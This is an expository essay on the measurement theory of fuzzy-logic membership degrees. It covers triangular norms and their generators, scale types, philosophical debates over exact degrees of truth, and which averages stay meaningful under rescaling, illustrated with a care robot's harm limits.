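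If "and" is the product, the only rescalings of membership degrees that preserve it are powers, x^r. Using 1 − x for "not" leaves only r = 1, because a rescaling that preserves 1 − x must keep 0.5 in place, and no other power does. Using the product family's "or", a + b − ab, also leaves only r = 1, even without "not". Only functions of the form 1 − (1 − x)^r preserve that rule, and the only power of that form is the identity.

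Esteva and Godo describe a closer connection between the product and the Łukasiewicz rule, using a connective for "if". In the product family, the degree of "if a then b" is the largest degree that, multiplied by a, does not exceed b. This is 1 when a is at most b, and b/a otherwise. The Łukasiewicz "and" of a and b is then a times the negation of "if a then not b", where the negation of x is 1 − x. For the bruise, a is 0.8 for "avoidable" and b is 0.6 for "harmful", so "if a then not b" has degree 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the Łukasiewicz "and" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Someone who accepts the product, its "if" and this negation can therefore define the Łukasiewicz rule from them.

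| Connectives in use | Rescalings they survive |
|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | every increasing φ |
| Minimum, maximum and 1 − x | increasing φ with φ(1 − x) = 1 − φ(x) |
| Product "and" alone | x^r with r > 0 |
| Product "and" with its dual "or", or with 1 − x | the identity |
| Łukasiewicz "and" or "or" | the identity |

Choosing connectives thus assumes a scale type. If the designers have only ranked their outcomes, they can't use anything below the first row without assuming information they didn't collect. If they used only the order of people's ratio judgements, their degrees are unique up to a power, and rescaling by a power is exactly what the product on its own allows. Degrees on an interval scale with actual clear cases at both ends are absolute, so all the connectives are available, though this doesn't make any of them the right one. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe has objected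 to degrees of this kind because of what the connectives require.

### Addition in disguise

One could also derive the scale from the connective. Luce and Narens (1981) argue that order alone is far too weak for measurement, and that the numbers must preserve some further structure, such as an operation. For length, that operation is laying rods end to end, and for membership degrees it might be "and".

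It can do so only if it is continuous and Archimedean. Archimedean means that combining any degree strictly between 0 and 1 with itself often enough brings it below any positive degree. In *Triangular norms. Position paper III*, Klement and colleagues prove that every triangular norm of this kind can be computed by addition. Each has an additive generator, a continuous and strictly decreasing function t with t(1) = 0. To combine two degrees, one converts them with t, adds the results and converts the sum back. If the sum is larger than t(0), the answer is 0.

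| Rule for "and" | Generator t(a) | Sum for the bruise | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | −ln a | 0.51 + 0.22 = 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Hamacher product, ab/(a + b − ab) | (1 − a)/a | 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92 | 0.52 |

One can measure the generator by counting copies of a reference degree, much as one measures a plank with a short stick. Copies of the reference, say 0.9, are combined until the result falls below the degree being measured. Under the product, four copies give 0.66 and five give 0.59, so 0.6 measures between four and five references. Two copies give 0.81 and three give 0.73, so 0.8 measures between two and three. A reference closer to 1 gives a finer measurement. The Archimedean condition guarantees that a finite number of copies is enough. Changing the reference multiplies every value by the same factor, as changing from feet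 to metres does, so the generator is on a ratio scale.

Whether the degrees also have a free unit depends on t(0). For the product, t(0) is infinite, so there is no largest amount to use as the unit, and the free factor in the generator becomes a free power in the degrees. For the Łukasiewicz rule, t(0) is finite, so everyone can use it as a common unit.

Klement and colleagues also prove that every continuous Archimedean triangular norm is a rescaled version of either the product or the Łukasiewicz rule. The Hamacher product, for example, is a rescaled ordinary product. So an experimenter who knows only how people order compound cases can't establish that they multiply degrees, because a different formula would fit the same ordering equally well if the degrees were assigned differently. But the experimenter can find out, without settling on particular degrees, whether two parts that both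 apply to some degree can ever make a compound that doesn't apply at all. If they can, the rule is a rescaled Łukasiewicz rule.

The minimum has no generator, because combining 0.6 with itself gives 0.6 however many times one repeats it. It is as if a rod and its copy laid end to end were no longer than the rod alone, so the minimum can't supply a unit. This property also makes a large difference when a proof combines many moments or many components.

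The comparison with length has a weak point, because people can lay two rods end to end and hold a third beside them, but they can't do this with "harmful" and "avoidable". The nearest equivalent is a matching judgement, in which someone looks for a clearly harmful outcome to which "harmful and avoidable" applies exactly as fully as it does to the bruise. Because that outcome has harm degree 1, its degree in "avoidable" is also its degree in the compound. A match at 0.48 would support the product rule and a match at 0.4 the Łukasiewicz rule, assuming the bruise's degrees in "harmful" and "avoidable" are right.

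Bilgiç and Türkşen (1995), in *Measurement-theoretic justification of connectives in fuzzy set theory*, examined which conditions would justify continuous triangular norms and yield scales on which addition and multiplication are meaningful. They found that the Archimedean axiom and natural bounds are crucial for reaching ratio and absolute scales. They also require modellers either to accept the conditions as normative or to test them on people before building the model. The care robot's designers could accept as normative the condition that grouping makes no difference, because a specification shouldn't depend on where its author puts the brackets. The Archimedean axiom would be harder to defend this way, so they would probably have to test it.

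*The Archimedean assumption in fuzzy set theory* (Bilgiç, 1996) questions whether the axiom is valid for fuzzy sets and connects the question with the type of vagueness they model. A long conjunction shows why one might doubt the axiom. If an outcome meets each of 22 vague requirements to degree 0.9, then under the product it meets all of them together to a degree just under 0.1. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, ten such requirements are enough to bring the degree to 0. Someone may reasonably think that an outcome which nearly meets every requirement nearly meets the whole list. That person rejects the Archimedean axiom for "and", and so also loses the unit that the axiom would have helped to establish.

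### Experiments on "and"

Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno tested the minimum and the product in 1979, and according to Douven both did rather poorly. In 1983 Zimmermann and Zysno reported better results in a decision-making task for a compensatory rule, under which a high degree in one part can partly make up for a low degree in the other. Their rule mixes the product with its dual "or" in adjustable proportions. An equal mixture gives the bruise √(0.48 × 0.92), or about 0.66, which is more than any triangular norm can give.

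Douven compared 15 rules, using pictures of blue vases. The materials came from the earlier experiments on colours and container shapes, which had already provided predicted degrees for "blue" and "vase". Each of 49 shapes appeared in ten colours between blue and green, which made 490 pictures. The analysis included 205 people, each of whom saw 60 pictures chosen at random and used a slider from −50 to 50 to show how strongly they agreed that the picture represented a blue vase. This produced about 12,300 answers. (The paper gives 100,450, which would be right if everyone had judged all 490 pictures.)

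For each rule, Douven combined the predicted degrees for "blue" and "vase" and fitted a statistical model that predicts the slider answers from the combined degree. The models allowed people to differ in where they started on the slider and how far they moved it. The table gives R², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect model.

| Basis for predicting the answers | R² |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.41 |
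| Product | 0.42 |
| Łukasiewicz "and" | 0.42 |
| Best adjustable triangular norm | 0.56 |
| Zimmermann and Zysno's compensatory rule | 0.64 |
| "Blue" and "vase" with separate weights | 0.81 |
| Separate weights plus a weight for their product | 0.82 |

The three standard rules fit about equally badly, so the experiment gives almost no reason to prefer one over the others. The compensatory rule did best when its mixture was 89% "or", which is strange for a rule meant to model "and". Douven instead recommends a formula with weights estimated from the data. The formula sets the degree of "blue vase" at about 0.80 times the degree of "blue", plus 0.03 times the degree of "vase", plus 0.17 times their product. For one picture with predicted degrees of 0.89 for "blue" and 0.78 for "vase", the minimum gives 0.78, the product 0.69 and the fitted formula 0.85.

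Using a different scale for the parts would probably not make the triangular norms fit. Every triangular norm gives 0 when one part has degree 0, whatever φ is. But in the fitted model, a shape that was not a vase at all gained about 57 of the slider's 100 points as its colour went from clear green to clear blue. The formula gives a degree of 0.80 as a "blue vase" to a perfectly blue object that is not a vase.

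That number also raises the question of what people were judging. Douven suggests that colour had more influence because the colours on the screen were real while the shapes were stylised, and because real vases vary a lot in shape. The question also didn't contain the word "and", so some people may have moved the slider to the right simply because the object was blue. But the effect isn't limited to these pictures. Hampton had already found that people apply a compound concept to things that fall outside one of its component concepts, and had predicted their answers with a similar weighted formula.

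Douven's results come from one combination of colour and shape, and nobody knows what weights people would give to "harmful" and "avoidable". Estimating them would take a new experiment for each pair of words, and the resulting formula would need more than an ordinal scale because it adds and multiplies degrees. The formula might also be a poor rule for a specification. With weights like those for blue vases, a fracture that nobody could have prevented would be "harmful and avoidable" to degree 0.80. The designers could reasonably choose the minimum instead, which gives 0. They should then publish the rule with the specification, because people reading the phrase in its ordinary sense may combine the two words differently.

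## Whether one correct assignment of numbers exists

Any rescaling of the degrees changes the results of the Łukasiewicz rule for "and", and of the product rule when 1 − x stands for "not". Designers who use these rules therefore need exact harm degrees, and something has to determine which degrees are correct. In 1998 Keefe compared degrees of truth with measurements of physical quantities and argued that nothing determines the correct degrees for vague words. The argument applies to membership degrees too, because the harm degree of a bump is the degree of truth of the sentence "A bump is harmful".

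### Keefe's argument from measurement

For any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Keefe argues that numbers can represent something exactly only if it has the same property, called connectedness, which a ranking of outcomes also needs. Length is connected because, for any two rods, one is at least as long as the other.

Words with several dimensions often fail this condition. Marrano (2016) gives the example of "intelligent" in *Truth from Comparison*. People can be intelligent in different ways, so it is hard to decide whether "Einstein is intelligent" is truer than "Mozart is intelligent".

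"Harmful" has the same difficulty once a list includes harms of different kinds. Suppose the care robot leaves a small bruise on the person one morning, and on another sends their nephew a picture of them half dressed. People may be unable to say whether "harmful" applies more fully to the bruise or to the breach of privacy. If the two were tied, "harmful" would apply more fully to a slightly larger bruise than to the breach. People who still can't choose after the bruise gets larger were therefore not treating the two as equal.

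No pair of numbers can represent this situation exactly. If the bruise has degree 0.36 and the breach 0.30, the bruise ranks higher, and if the degrees are equal, the two tie.

Keefe's other objection applies even when people can compare every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* says that mainstream fuzzy logic rests on a fundamental assumption that the degrees of a compound sentence's parts determine the degree of the whole. If no rescaling of the degrees preserves the connectives, this assumption commits a theorist to one exact degree for every sentence. Keefe asks what could make a coat red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Comparing the coat with other coats determines only how it ranks in redness.

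The two objections affect different users of fuzzy logic. Designers who use only the minimum and maximum don't need exact values, because an increasing rescaling changes nothing they rely on, but they still need connectedness. Designers who have judgements about gaps, and clear cases at both ends, can reply that they have more than an order. But those judgements would have to be fine enough to separate 0.16 from 0.17, and different people would have to make the same ones. People in the experiments on "likely" and "possible" often disagreed even about the order of the cases.

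Keefe also suggests that exact degrees may seem plausible because people confuse the degree to which "tall" applies with height, which does have exact values. Smith replied in 2003 that the two are distinct. In Marrano's example, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, at 2.18 metres, is taller than Michael Jordan, at 1.98 metres, but both are completely tall. The reply shows that degrees of truth are not heights, but it doesn't provide a way to find the exact degrees.

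Varying one dimension at a time can restore connectedness only within each dimension. Collins (2021), which PhilArchive lists as citing Keefe's article, models gender as a paradox with many dimensions and shows how differences in testosterone alone can form a gradual series. The designers could likewise rank bruises by size and disclosures by how much they reveal. Each ranking would be connected, but the two together wouldn't determine how a particular bruise compares with a particular disclosure.

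### Many acceptable membership functions

Smith's theory of fuzzy plurivaluationism, in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), accepts that truth comes in degrees but denies that a vague statement must have a unique meaning. The way people use "harmful" rules out some membership functions, such as one that gives a fracture a lower degree than a startle. Many functions remain, and nothing about the word's meaning singles out one as correct. Each gives every outcome an exact degree, so the connectives work as usual within it. "A bump is harmful to degree 0.16" is true on some acceptable functions and false on others.

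This answers the objection about exact values by dropping the claim that there is only one set of them. It also changes what it means to be unable to compare a bruise with a breach of privacy. Every acceptable function ranks the two, but some put the bruise higher and others the breach, so the ranking is unsettled. Someone who thinks that neither is more clearly harmful, and that they are not equal, will find this unsatisfactory. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) discusses both kinds of approach to failed comparisons, attributing them to vagueness or to parity, a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal.

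If several functions are equally correct, a proof that uses only one of them may depend on the choice, so the bound has to hold on all of them. Suppose both care robot teams' lists are acceptable and the limit is "harm degree stays below 0.2". A robot that sometimes startles people and does nothing worse meets the limit on the first list, where a startle has degree 0.04, but not on the second, where a startle has degree exactly 0.2. Only a robot that causes none of the four harms meets the limit on both lists.

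Including more functions makes the guarantee stronger but harder to prove. In the extreme case, people have only a ranking with fixed ends, and every function that preserves it is acceptable. For any outcome whose degree is strictly between 0 and 1, some acceptable function raises it above 0.2. So the limit of 0.2 holds under every acceptable function only if every outcome the robot can cause has degree 0. A limit of 0.9 would rule out the same robots, so the choice of number would make no difference.

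The designers therefore need a narrower set of functions, and they have to decide where it ends. Bumps stay within the limit if their acceptable degrees run from 0.10 to 0.19, but exceed it if the range extends to 0.21. Keefe asked what makes 0.16 correct, and the designers now have to explain what makes 0.19 the highest acceptable degree. This is a problem for using the theory in proofs, but it matters less when the degrees are well below the limit. If no sensible function gives a bump more than 0.1, nobody needs to know exactly where the set ends.

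To check a limit on "harmful" alone, we need only the highest degree that any acceptable function gives each outcome. For a compound phrase, we have to calculate the degree under each function separately. With the minimum for "and", a bruise is "harmful and not harmful" to degree 0.36 on the first team's list and 0.4 on the second team's. Combining the highest degree of each part, 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.64 for "not harmful", would give 0.6, which is too high on both lists. A proof based on 0.6 would be safe, but it might lead us to reject a robot that meets the limit under every acceptable function.

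In a 2019 chapter listed on PhilArchive, Smith returns to the complaint about precision and explores parallels between it and an objection to Bayesian epistemology, which represents how strongly someone believes a claim by a single number. The complaint is therefore not unique to fuzzy logic, but the parallel does not resolve it.

### "Truer than" without numbers

Another response is to keep the comparisons and give up the numbers. In *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”*, Weatherson (2003) asked how well a theory could avoid Keefe's objections if it dropped degrees and treated the relation "at least as true as" as basic. Weatherson (2005) developed such a theory in *True, Truer, Truest*. In it, "truer than" is only a partial order, so some pairs of sentences cannot be ranked against each other.

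Weatherson points out that many ordinary comparatives are like this, including "smarter" and "tougher". People are still strongly tempted to rank everything in a single line. Intelligence tests, for example, give everyone a number, even though "more intelligent than" does not order everyone that way.

The main argument against a linear order doesn't depend on words with several dimensions. It uses three principles about "truer than":

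- "A and B" is as true as it can be without being truer than either part.
- "Not" reverses the order.
- Contradictions are completely false.

Suppose "A bump is harmful" is borderline, neither completely true nor completely false. If the order is linear, either this sentence is at least as true as "A bump is not harmful", or the reverse holds. In the first case, by the principle about "and", "A bump is harmful and not harmful" is exactly as true as "A bump is not harmful". This contradiction is completely false, so "A bump is not harmful" is completely false too, which makes "A bump is harmful" completely true. In the second case, similar steps show that "A bump is harmful" is completely false. Both cases contradict the assumption that the sentence is borderline.

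The proof is valid, but a fuzzy logician can reject the principle about contradictions. On the first team's list, the minimum rule gives "A bump is harmful and not harmful" a degree of 0.16, so anyone who uses that rule already accepts that contradictions can be partly true. Readers who find partly true contradictions absurd have a reason to give up linearity.

Giving up the linear order also has odd results. On Weatherson's theory, no borderline bruise can be more harmful than not, even one that nearly everyone would call harmful. Jonathan Schaffer raised a related objection, which also applies to harms. Suppose a bump is a middling borderline case and a bruise is almost a clear case. "A bump is harmful" then seems truer than "A bruise is not harmful", but on Weatherson's theory it can't be. Weatherson replies that such comparisons only seem right to people who still assume a linear order.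 This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up judgements that seem quite secure.

Elizabeth Harman objected that the theory may leave too many pairs of cases unordered. If the boundaries of "honest" and "hexagonal" can vary independently, then on the theory an almost clear case of honesty is not truer than a barely borderline case of a hexagon. This is less of a problem for harms, since they all fall under one word, "harmful". People can insist that anyone who counts a mildly embarrassing remark as harmful must also count a bad bruise. That makes the two comparable without requiring every bruise to be comparable with every remark.

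A partial order has no number such as 0.2 to use as a limit, so a specification has to set the threshold with a reference case, which is a concrete outcome. Suppose the designers choose a bump. In the table, "worse" means that "harmful" applies more fully, and "milder" means that it applies less fully. The breach of privacy is a borderline case that people can't rank against a bump.

| Outcome | Not worse than a bump | At most as harmful as a bump | Milder than a bump |
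|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | yes | yes | yes |
| An equally harmful bump | yes | yes | no |
| Breach of privacy | yes | no | no |
| Bruise | no | no | no |

With a linear order, the first two tests are equivalent, and the third differs from them only for ties. With a partial order, a proof that nothing the robot does is worse than a bump leaves the breach of privacy possible, while a proof that everything it does is milder than a bump rules the breach out. The weaker proof still rules out the worst intrusions, because a completely clear case of any kind of harm is worse than every borderline case.

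It is also easy to make mistakes when combining results stated with "not worse than". A bruise may be not worse than the breach of privacy, and the breach not worse than a bump, even though the bruise is worse than the bump. "Milder than" and "at most as harmful as" don't have this problem.

The two wordings also differ when many functions are acceptable. Let "worse than a bump" mean that an outcome has a higher degree than a bump on every acceptable function. An outcome is then "not worse than a bump" if its degree is no higher than a bump's on at least one of these functions, but it is "milder than a bump" only if its degree is lower on all of them. Someone who wants protection against every reasonable reading of "harmful" should ask for "milder than a bump".

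### Numbers derived from comparisons

Marrano also begins with comparisons, but proves when numbers can represent them. The comparisons cover all sentences in a formal language, including compound ones. They must be transitive, and every sentence must be as true as itself. Replacing parts of a compound sentence with equally true ones must not change how true the compound is. Theorems of the chosen logic must be completely true, as must "if A then B" exactly when A is no truer than B. A contradiction must be less true than a theorem.

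For Łukasiewicz logic, these conditions and two further ones give the following results.

| Conditions on the comparisons | Assignments of degrees from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The basic conditions | At least one never reverses the order, but it may tie sentences that the comparisons separate. |
| Any two sentences are also comparable | Exactly one never reverses the order, though it may still create ties. |
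| The comparisons are also Archimedean | Exactly one exists, and its order matches the comparisons completely. |

"Archimedean" here means that for any sentences A and B, if A is not completely false, joining enough copies of A with the Łukasiewicz "or" produces a compound at least as true as B.

In the middle row, comparisons alone determine every degree, which seems to contradict Keefe. The extra information comes from compound sentences. In Łukasiewicz logic, the degree of "if A then B" falls short of 1 by the amount that A's degree exceeds B's, so comparing two such conditionals amounts to comparing the gaps between their parts' degrees. On the first team's list, "If a bump is harmful, so is a startle" has degree 0.88, and "If a bruise is harmful, so is a bump" has degree 0.80. On the second team's list, both have degree 0.80. The teams agree about the order of the outcomes but disagree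 about whether the first conditional is truer than the second.

In Gödel logic, whose "and" is the minimum, a conditional that is not completely true has the degree of its second part. The two conditionals have degrees of 0.04 and 0.16 on the first list, and 0.2 and 0.4 on the second. Both teams rank the second conditional higher, so comparing the conditionals gives no information beyond the ranking of outcomes. Marrano shows that in this logic every strictly increasing rescaling that keeps 0 and 1 fixed represents the same comparisons.

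The unique degrees therefore depend on both the comparisons and the chosen logic, and Marrano acknowledges that the theory doesn't determine which logic to choose. The theory also needs an enormous number of comparisons. Keefe could reply that a settled order for every pair of compound sentences is no more plausible than a coat being red to exactly degree 0.322.

Still, the result clarifies what a number in a theorem could mean. For Marrano, a degree is an artefact of the model, a useful way to record an outcome's position among all the comparisons. Even the claim that a degree is below 0.2 can be stated without numbers. Joining four copies of "A bump is harmful" with the Łukasiewicz "or" gives a compound with four times the degree of one copy, up to 1. A bump's degree is below 0.2 exactly when this compound is less true than "A bump is not harmful". On the first list the two degrees are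 0.64 and 0.84, so the bump meets the bound. On the second they are 1 and 0.6, so it does not.

This translation is exact but hard to use. In ordinary speech, "A bump is harmful or a bump is harmful" is no truer than "A bump is harmful", so people can't easily judge what four copies of the sentence add. The person the robot helps out of bed would probably understand a comparison with a specific bruise much better.

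Other philosophers think only some of the numerical precision is an artefact of the model. Marrano reports Roy Cook's view that large differences between degrees usually reflect something real, while small ones often don't. The difference between 0.199 and 0.201 could then be meaningless, even though it determines whether a robot meets the limit. Keefe responded in 2012 that a theorist who discounts some features of a model must explain which features to trust. For a safety limit, that explanation would have to include how large a margin is enough.

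Marrano objects that the rules of the logic don't distinguish small differences from large ones. If "not" is 1 − x, a rescaling may move 0.51 to 0.99 but not 0.49 to 0.51, because the second change would cross the midpoint. Cook would need some other reason to say that the smaller change is the harmless one.

Marrano answers the problem of connectedness by allowing incomplete comparisons. If people can't rank a breach of privacy against a bruise, several assignments that order the two differently may fit the comparisons they do make. Marrano considers this lack of uniqueness "a fair price to pay" for avoiding false precision. A bound must then hold on every assignment that fits, as on Smith's view, but here people's comparisons determine which assignments fit.

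Even a unique assignment can give the same degree to two things that people judge differently. Suppose people can compare every pair of sentences, and they judge the brush of a sleeve slightly more harmful than no contact. They also judge that joining copies of "The brush is harmful" with the Łukasiewicz "or" never produces a sentence as true as "A bruise is harmful", however many copies are used. If a bruise has degree 0.36, the brush must have degree 0, because enough copies of any positive degree would add up to more than 0.36. No contact also has degree 0, so a proof that the harm degree stays at 0 would not rule out the brush.

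## Averaging and summing degrees

A comparison of means can depend on the scale used to score the outcomes, even when everyone agrees on how the outcomes rank. The mean is an obvious way to compare two robots, because someone choosing between them usually has a record of many outcomes for each and wants to reduce each record to one number. Developers also report mean scores when a language model grades text for harmfulness, and an expected harm is a mean weighted by probability.

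### A reversal

Suppose two care robots each make two attempts to help the person out of bed. Robot A makes no contact on one attempt and causes a bruise on the other. Robot B bumps the person both times.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on the first list | 0.18 | 0.16 | B |
| Mean on the second list | 0.3 | 0.4 | A |
| Maximum on the first list | 0.36 | 0.16 | B |
| Maximum on the second list | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |

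The mean makes B look safer to the first team and A look safer to the second, although both teams have the same record and rank the outcomes the same way. The maximum gives both teams the same answer because it depends only on the worst outcome on each record, and both teams rank a bruise above a bump.

A's mean is half the degree of a bruise, so B's mean is lower exactly when a bump lies less than halfway from no contact to a bruise. It does on the first list but not on the second, which is why the two lists order the means differently. A ranking can't settle whether a bump lies less than halfway, but people's answers could if they were asked whether the gap between no contact and a bump is smaller than the gap between a bump and a bruise.

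Some comparisons of means hold under every increasing rescaling. One robot's mean is always lower if, when both records are ordered from mildest to worst, its outcome is milder in some positions and worse in none. For example, a startle and a bump always have a lower mean than a bump and a bruise. A and B don't meet this condition, because A's outcome is milder in the first position but worse in the second. Whenever two records cross like this, each robot has the lower mean under some increasing rescaling.

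### Summaries that need only a ranking

Marichal and Mesiar catalogue the summaries that make sense when all the inputs share one ordinal scale. They call a summary F order invariant if, for every increasing function φ from the scale onto itself,

F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(F(x₁, …, xₙ)).

The mean fails this test, which the minimum and maximum passed as rules for "and" and "or". The mean of 0 and 0.36 is 0.18, whose square root is about 0.42, but the mean of their square roots, 0 and 0.6, is 0.3.

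An order-invariant summary can only return one of its input degrees, or 0 or 1. Suppose instead that it returned 0.18 for the degrees 0 and 0.36. Some increasing function φ leaves 0, 0.36 and 1 unchanged but moves 0.18 to 0.2. The inputs haven't changed, so the summary is still 0.18, but order invariance requires it to be 0.2.

If the summary must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in one degree can't make it jump, very few remain. On the interval from 0 to 1, they are the constants 0 and 1 and whatever one can build from the inputs using only minimum and maximum. If the order in which the attempts happened doesn't matter either, the non-constant ones are the order statistics, which are the smallest degree, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. For an odd number of attempts, the median is one of these. The median of three degrees x, y and z, for instance, is

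max(min(x, y), min(x, z), min(y, z)).

For a startle, a bump and a bruise on the first list, the smaller degrees in each pair are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. The largest of these is the median, which is the degree of the bump. With an even number of attempts, the usual median averages the two middle degrees, so it has the same problem as the mean, and for robots A and B it is the mean.

The designers could let the summary be on a different scale and require only that a rescaling preserve comparisons between summaries, but this would add almost no options. Marichal and Mesiar show that the continuous summaries that meet this weaker requirement are either constants or the same minimum and maximum formulas followed by a continuous, strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function.

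Dropping continuity allows more rules, some of them strange. The mode, or most frequent degree, is order invariant, but it can fall when an outcome gets worse. The mode of a startle and two bumps is a bump. If one bump becomes a bruise, the three degrees tie, and if ties go to the lowest degree, the mode drops to a startle. *On Comparison Meaningfulness of Aggregation Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 1999) describes a discontinuous rule that never falls when an outcome gets worse. It returns the top of the scale if any input is at the top, and the smallest input otherwise. A safety engineer might want a similar rule that reports 1 after any clear harm and the median otherwise. It doesn't use the gaps between degrees, but it depends on 1 marking a real clear case.

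The order statistics can ignore how often something happens. A robot that bruises someone once in a thousand attempts has the same maximum as one that does so every time. The designers can avoid this without assigning numbers to the outcomes. They could measure the share of attempts that end in something worse than a bump, or write a table for combining pairs of attempts, with entries such as "two bumps count as a bruise". With five outcomes there are 5²⁵ such tables, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, and rescaling the degrees doesn't change them, because their entries are outcomes. The theorems leave so few options because they cover only rules that work for every list of outcomes, whereas a table works for only one. Someone also has to justify each entry in the table.

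### Different kinds of harm

So far every degree has been on the same scale. Suppose instead that the designers rank injuries and privacy breaches separately and give each ranking its own scale of degrees. Robot C causes worse injuries, and robot D discloses more private information.

| | Robot C | Robot D | Lower maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.36 | 0.16 | |
| Privacy | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Maximum | 0.36 | 0.30 | D |
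| Maximum after taking square roots of the privacy degrees | 0.36 | 0.55 | C |

A different robot now counts as safer, although neither ranking has changed. Like the minimum of "harmful" and "avoidable", the maximum here depends on comparing degrees on one scale with degrees on another, and separate rankings don't provide those comparisons.

Marichal and Mesiar show that when each input has its own ordinal scale, a continuous summary whose comparisons stay the same under every rescaling is either constant or depends on only one input. The designers would have to compare robots on injuries alone or on privacy alone. A rule that treats the two kinds alike would give every robot the same score.

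Marichal and Mathonet explain the result with voters who each rate the candidates on a personal ordinal scale. Any continuous rule for combining the ratings either ignores them all or follows a single voter, whom they call a dictator. Designers who collected harm ratings from twenty people and could trust only each person's ranking would face the same problem. To avoid a dictator, Marichal and Mathonet assume commensurability: one person's rating can be compared with another's, so the same rescaling must apply to everyone. The minimum, the maximum and the other order statistics can then be used again.

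To put injuries and disclosures on a common scale, someone has to judge them against each other, for instance by deciding whether "harmful" applies more fully to a bump or to a photograph that the wrong person saw. Running both scales from 0 to 1 isn't enough, because the square root in the table changes the degrees between 0 and 1 while leaving the endpoints in place. Where people can't compare the two kinds of harm, the designers can set a separate limit for each and call one robot safer only if it does at least as well on both and better on at least one.

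Even measurements on ratio scales cannot be added if the scales differ, as Saaty (1996) points out in *Ratio Scales Are Fundamental in Decision Making*. C and D both have a total of 0.46. If the unit for the privacy degrees is arbitrary, the designers can halve those degrees, which makes the totals 0.41 and 0.31 and favours D, or double them, which makes the totals 0.56 and 0.76 and favours C. The ranking by product doesn't depend on the units, because changing either unit multiplies both robots' products by the same factor. C's product is 0.036 and D's is 0.048, so C is lower whatever the units. But a product is a poor measure of safety, because a robot that breaks bones and never discloses anything would score 0.

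### What stronger scales add

When all the cases share one scale, knowing the size of gaps or ratios makes more comparisons meaningful.

| Comparison | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum is higher than another | yes | yes | yes |
| One mean is higher than another | no | yes | yes |
| One sum is higher, equal numbers of cases | no | yes | yes |
| One sum is higher, unequal numbers of cases | no | no | yes |
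| One mean is a certain multiple of another | no | no | yes |
| One geometric mean is higher than another | no | no | yes |

On an interval scale, the admissible transformation ax + b turns a mean m into am + b. Both robots' means change in the same way, so the higher one stays higher. A sum S over n cases becomes aS + nb, and the extra nb is the same for both robots only if they have the same number of cases.

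Suppose one robot's incident log contains two bruises and another's contains four bumps. On the first list, the totals are 0.72 and 0.64, so the bruises come out worse. If every degree x becomes 0.1 + 0.9x, the totals are 0.848 and 0.976, and the bumps come out worse. The order reverses because the totals leave out attempts on which nothing happened. If both robots made four attempts and the first log includes its two attempts without contact, its new total is 1.048 and the bruises are worse again. So designers with an interval scale should add up degrees over equal numbers of attempts, not over incidents. If no contact has degree 0 because it is clearly harmless, the zero is fixed and this reversal can't happen.

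The geometric mean multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. Ferrante and colleagues compare five temperatures in Paris with five in Rome. Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27), but Rome has the higher one in Fahrenheit (48.17 against 46.74). A more basic defect for harm degrees is that a single attempt without contact makes the geometric mean 0.

The geometric mean is more reliable than the ordinary mean in one case, when a measurement fixes degrees only up to a power, as the order of people's ratio judgements does. Replacing every degree x with x^r then raises the geometric mean to the power r, so the order of any two geometric means stays the same. The same change can reverse the order of two ordinary means, as the square root did for robots A and B. A much milder power would have been enough. Raising the first list's degrees to the power 0.85 moves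 a bump to about 0.21 and a bruise to about 0.42, which makes the two robots' means almost equal.

### Football numbers and raffle tickets

In 1951 Stevens turned the scale types into rules about which statistics researchers may use. Medians were permissible for ordinal data, but means required an interval scale and geometric means required a ratio scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the principle that researchers should use only statistics that are invariant to changes between legitimate representations. Many statisticians thought this was bad advice.

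The most famous reply is a story by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A professor sells cloth numbers from a vending machine to university football teams, which use them only to tell players apart. The second-year students buy theirs first, and the first-year students then complain that they got lower ones. A statistician calculates the mean of the first-year students' numbers and finds that chance would hardly ever produce one so low. The professor objects that nobody may average football numbers, and the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws many new samples from the machine and finds only two with a mean that low.

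Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, accept the statistician's conclusion but deny that it refutes Stevens, because it is about the machine and not the players. The mean measures the machine's bias towards low numbers, which has more structure than a player's identity. Drawing from two machines in turn gives a mean halfway between their separate means, much as mixing equal amounts of warm and cold water gives a temperature in between. Zand Scholten and Borsboom prove from this that the bias is on an interval scale, so even Stevens's rules permit the test. They also report that Lord wrote a follow-up in 1954, which almost nobody cites. In it he advised people who want a conclusion about an ordinal property to use methods that rely only on order, whatever the scale.

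Harm degrees have a similar legitimate use. Suppose the care robot's mean harm degree rises after a software update by more than chance would explain. Whichever team's list is used, this is good evidence that the robot's behaviour has changed, because a robot that behaves as before should produce much the same mean. It isn't yet evidence that the behaviour has got worse.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that data alone don't determine a scale type. In their example, guests at a reception received numbered tickets in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won a raffle. One guest used 126 as a label when she checked whether her ticket matched, and then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. Another, who had ticket 56, used it as a position in an order when he realised that he had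 arrived too early to win. This is a good objection to software that requires a scale type before it will calculate anything, but a weaker one to measurement theory, which, as Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply, allows one set of numbers to represent several properties.

Velleman and Wilkinson's other main argument, which they take from the statistician John Tukey, is harder to answer. Real instruments are never perfectly calibrated, so few measurements strictly reach an interval scale, but treating the rest as rankings would discard most of their information. The same is true of harm degrees. If people's judgements about gaps place a bump somewhere between 0.14 and 0.17 and a bruise at 0.36, they don't establish an exact interval scale, but B's mean is lower than A's throughout that range.

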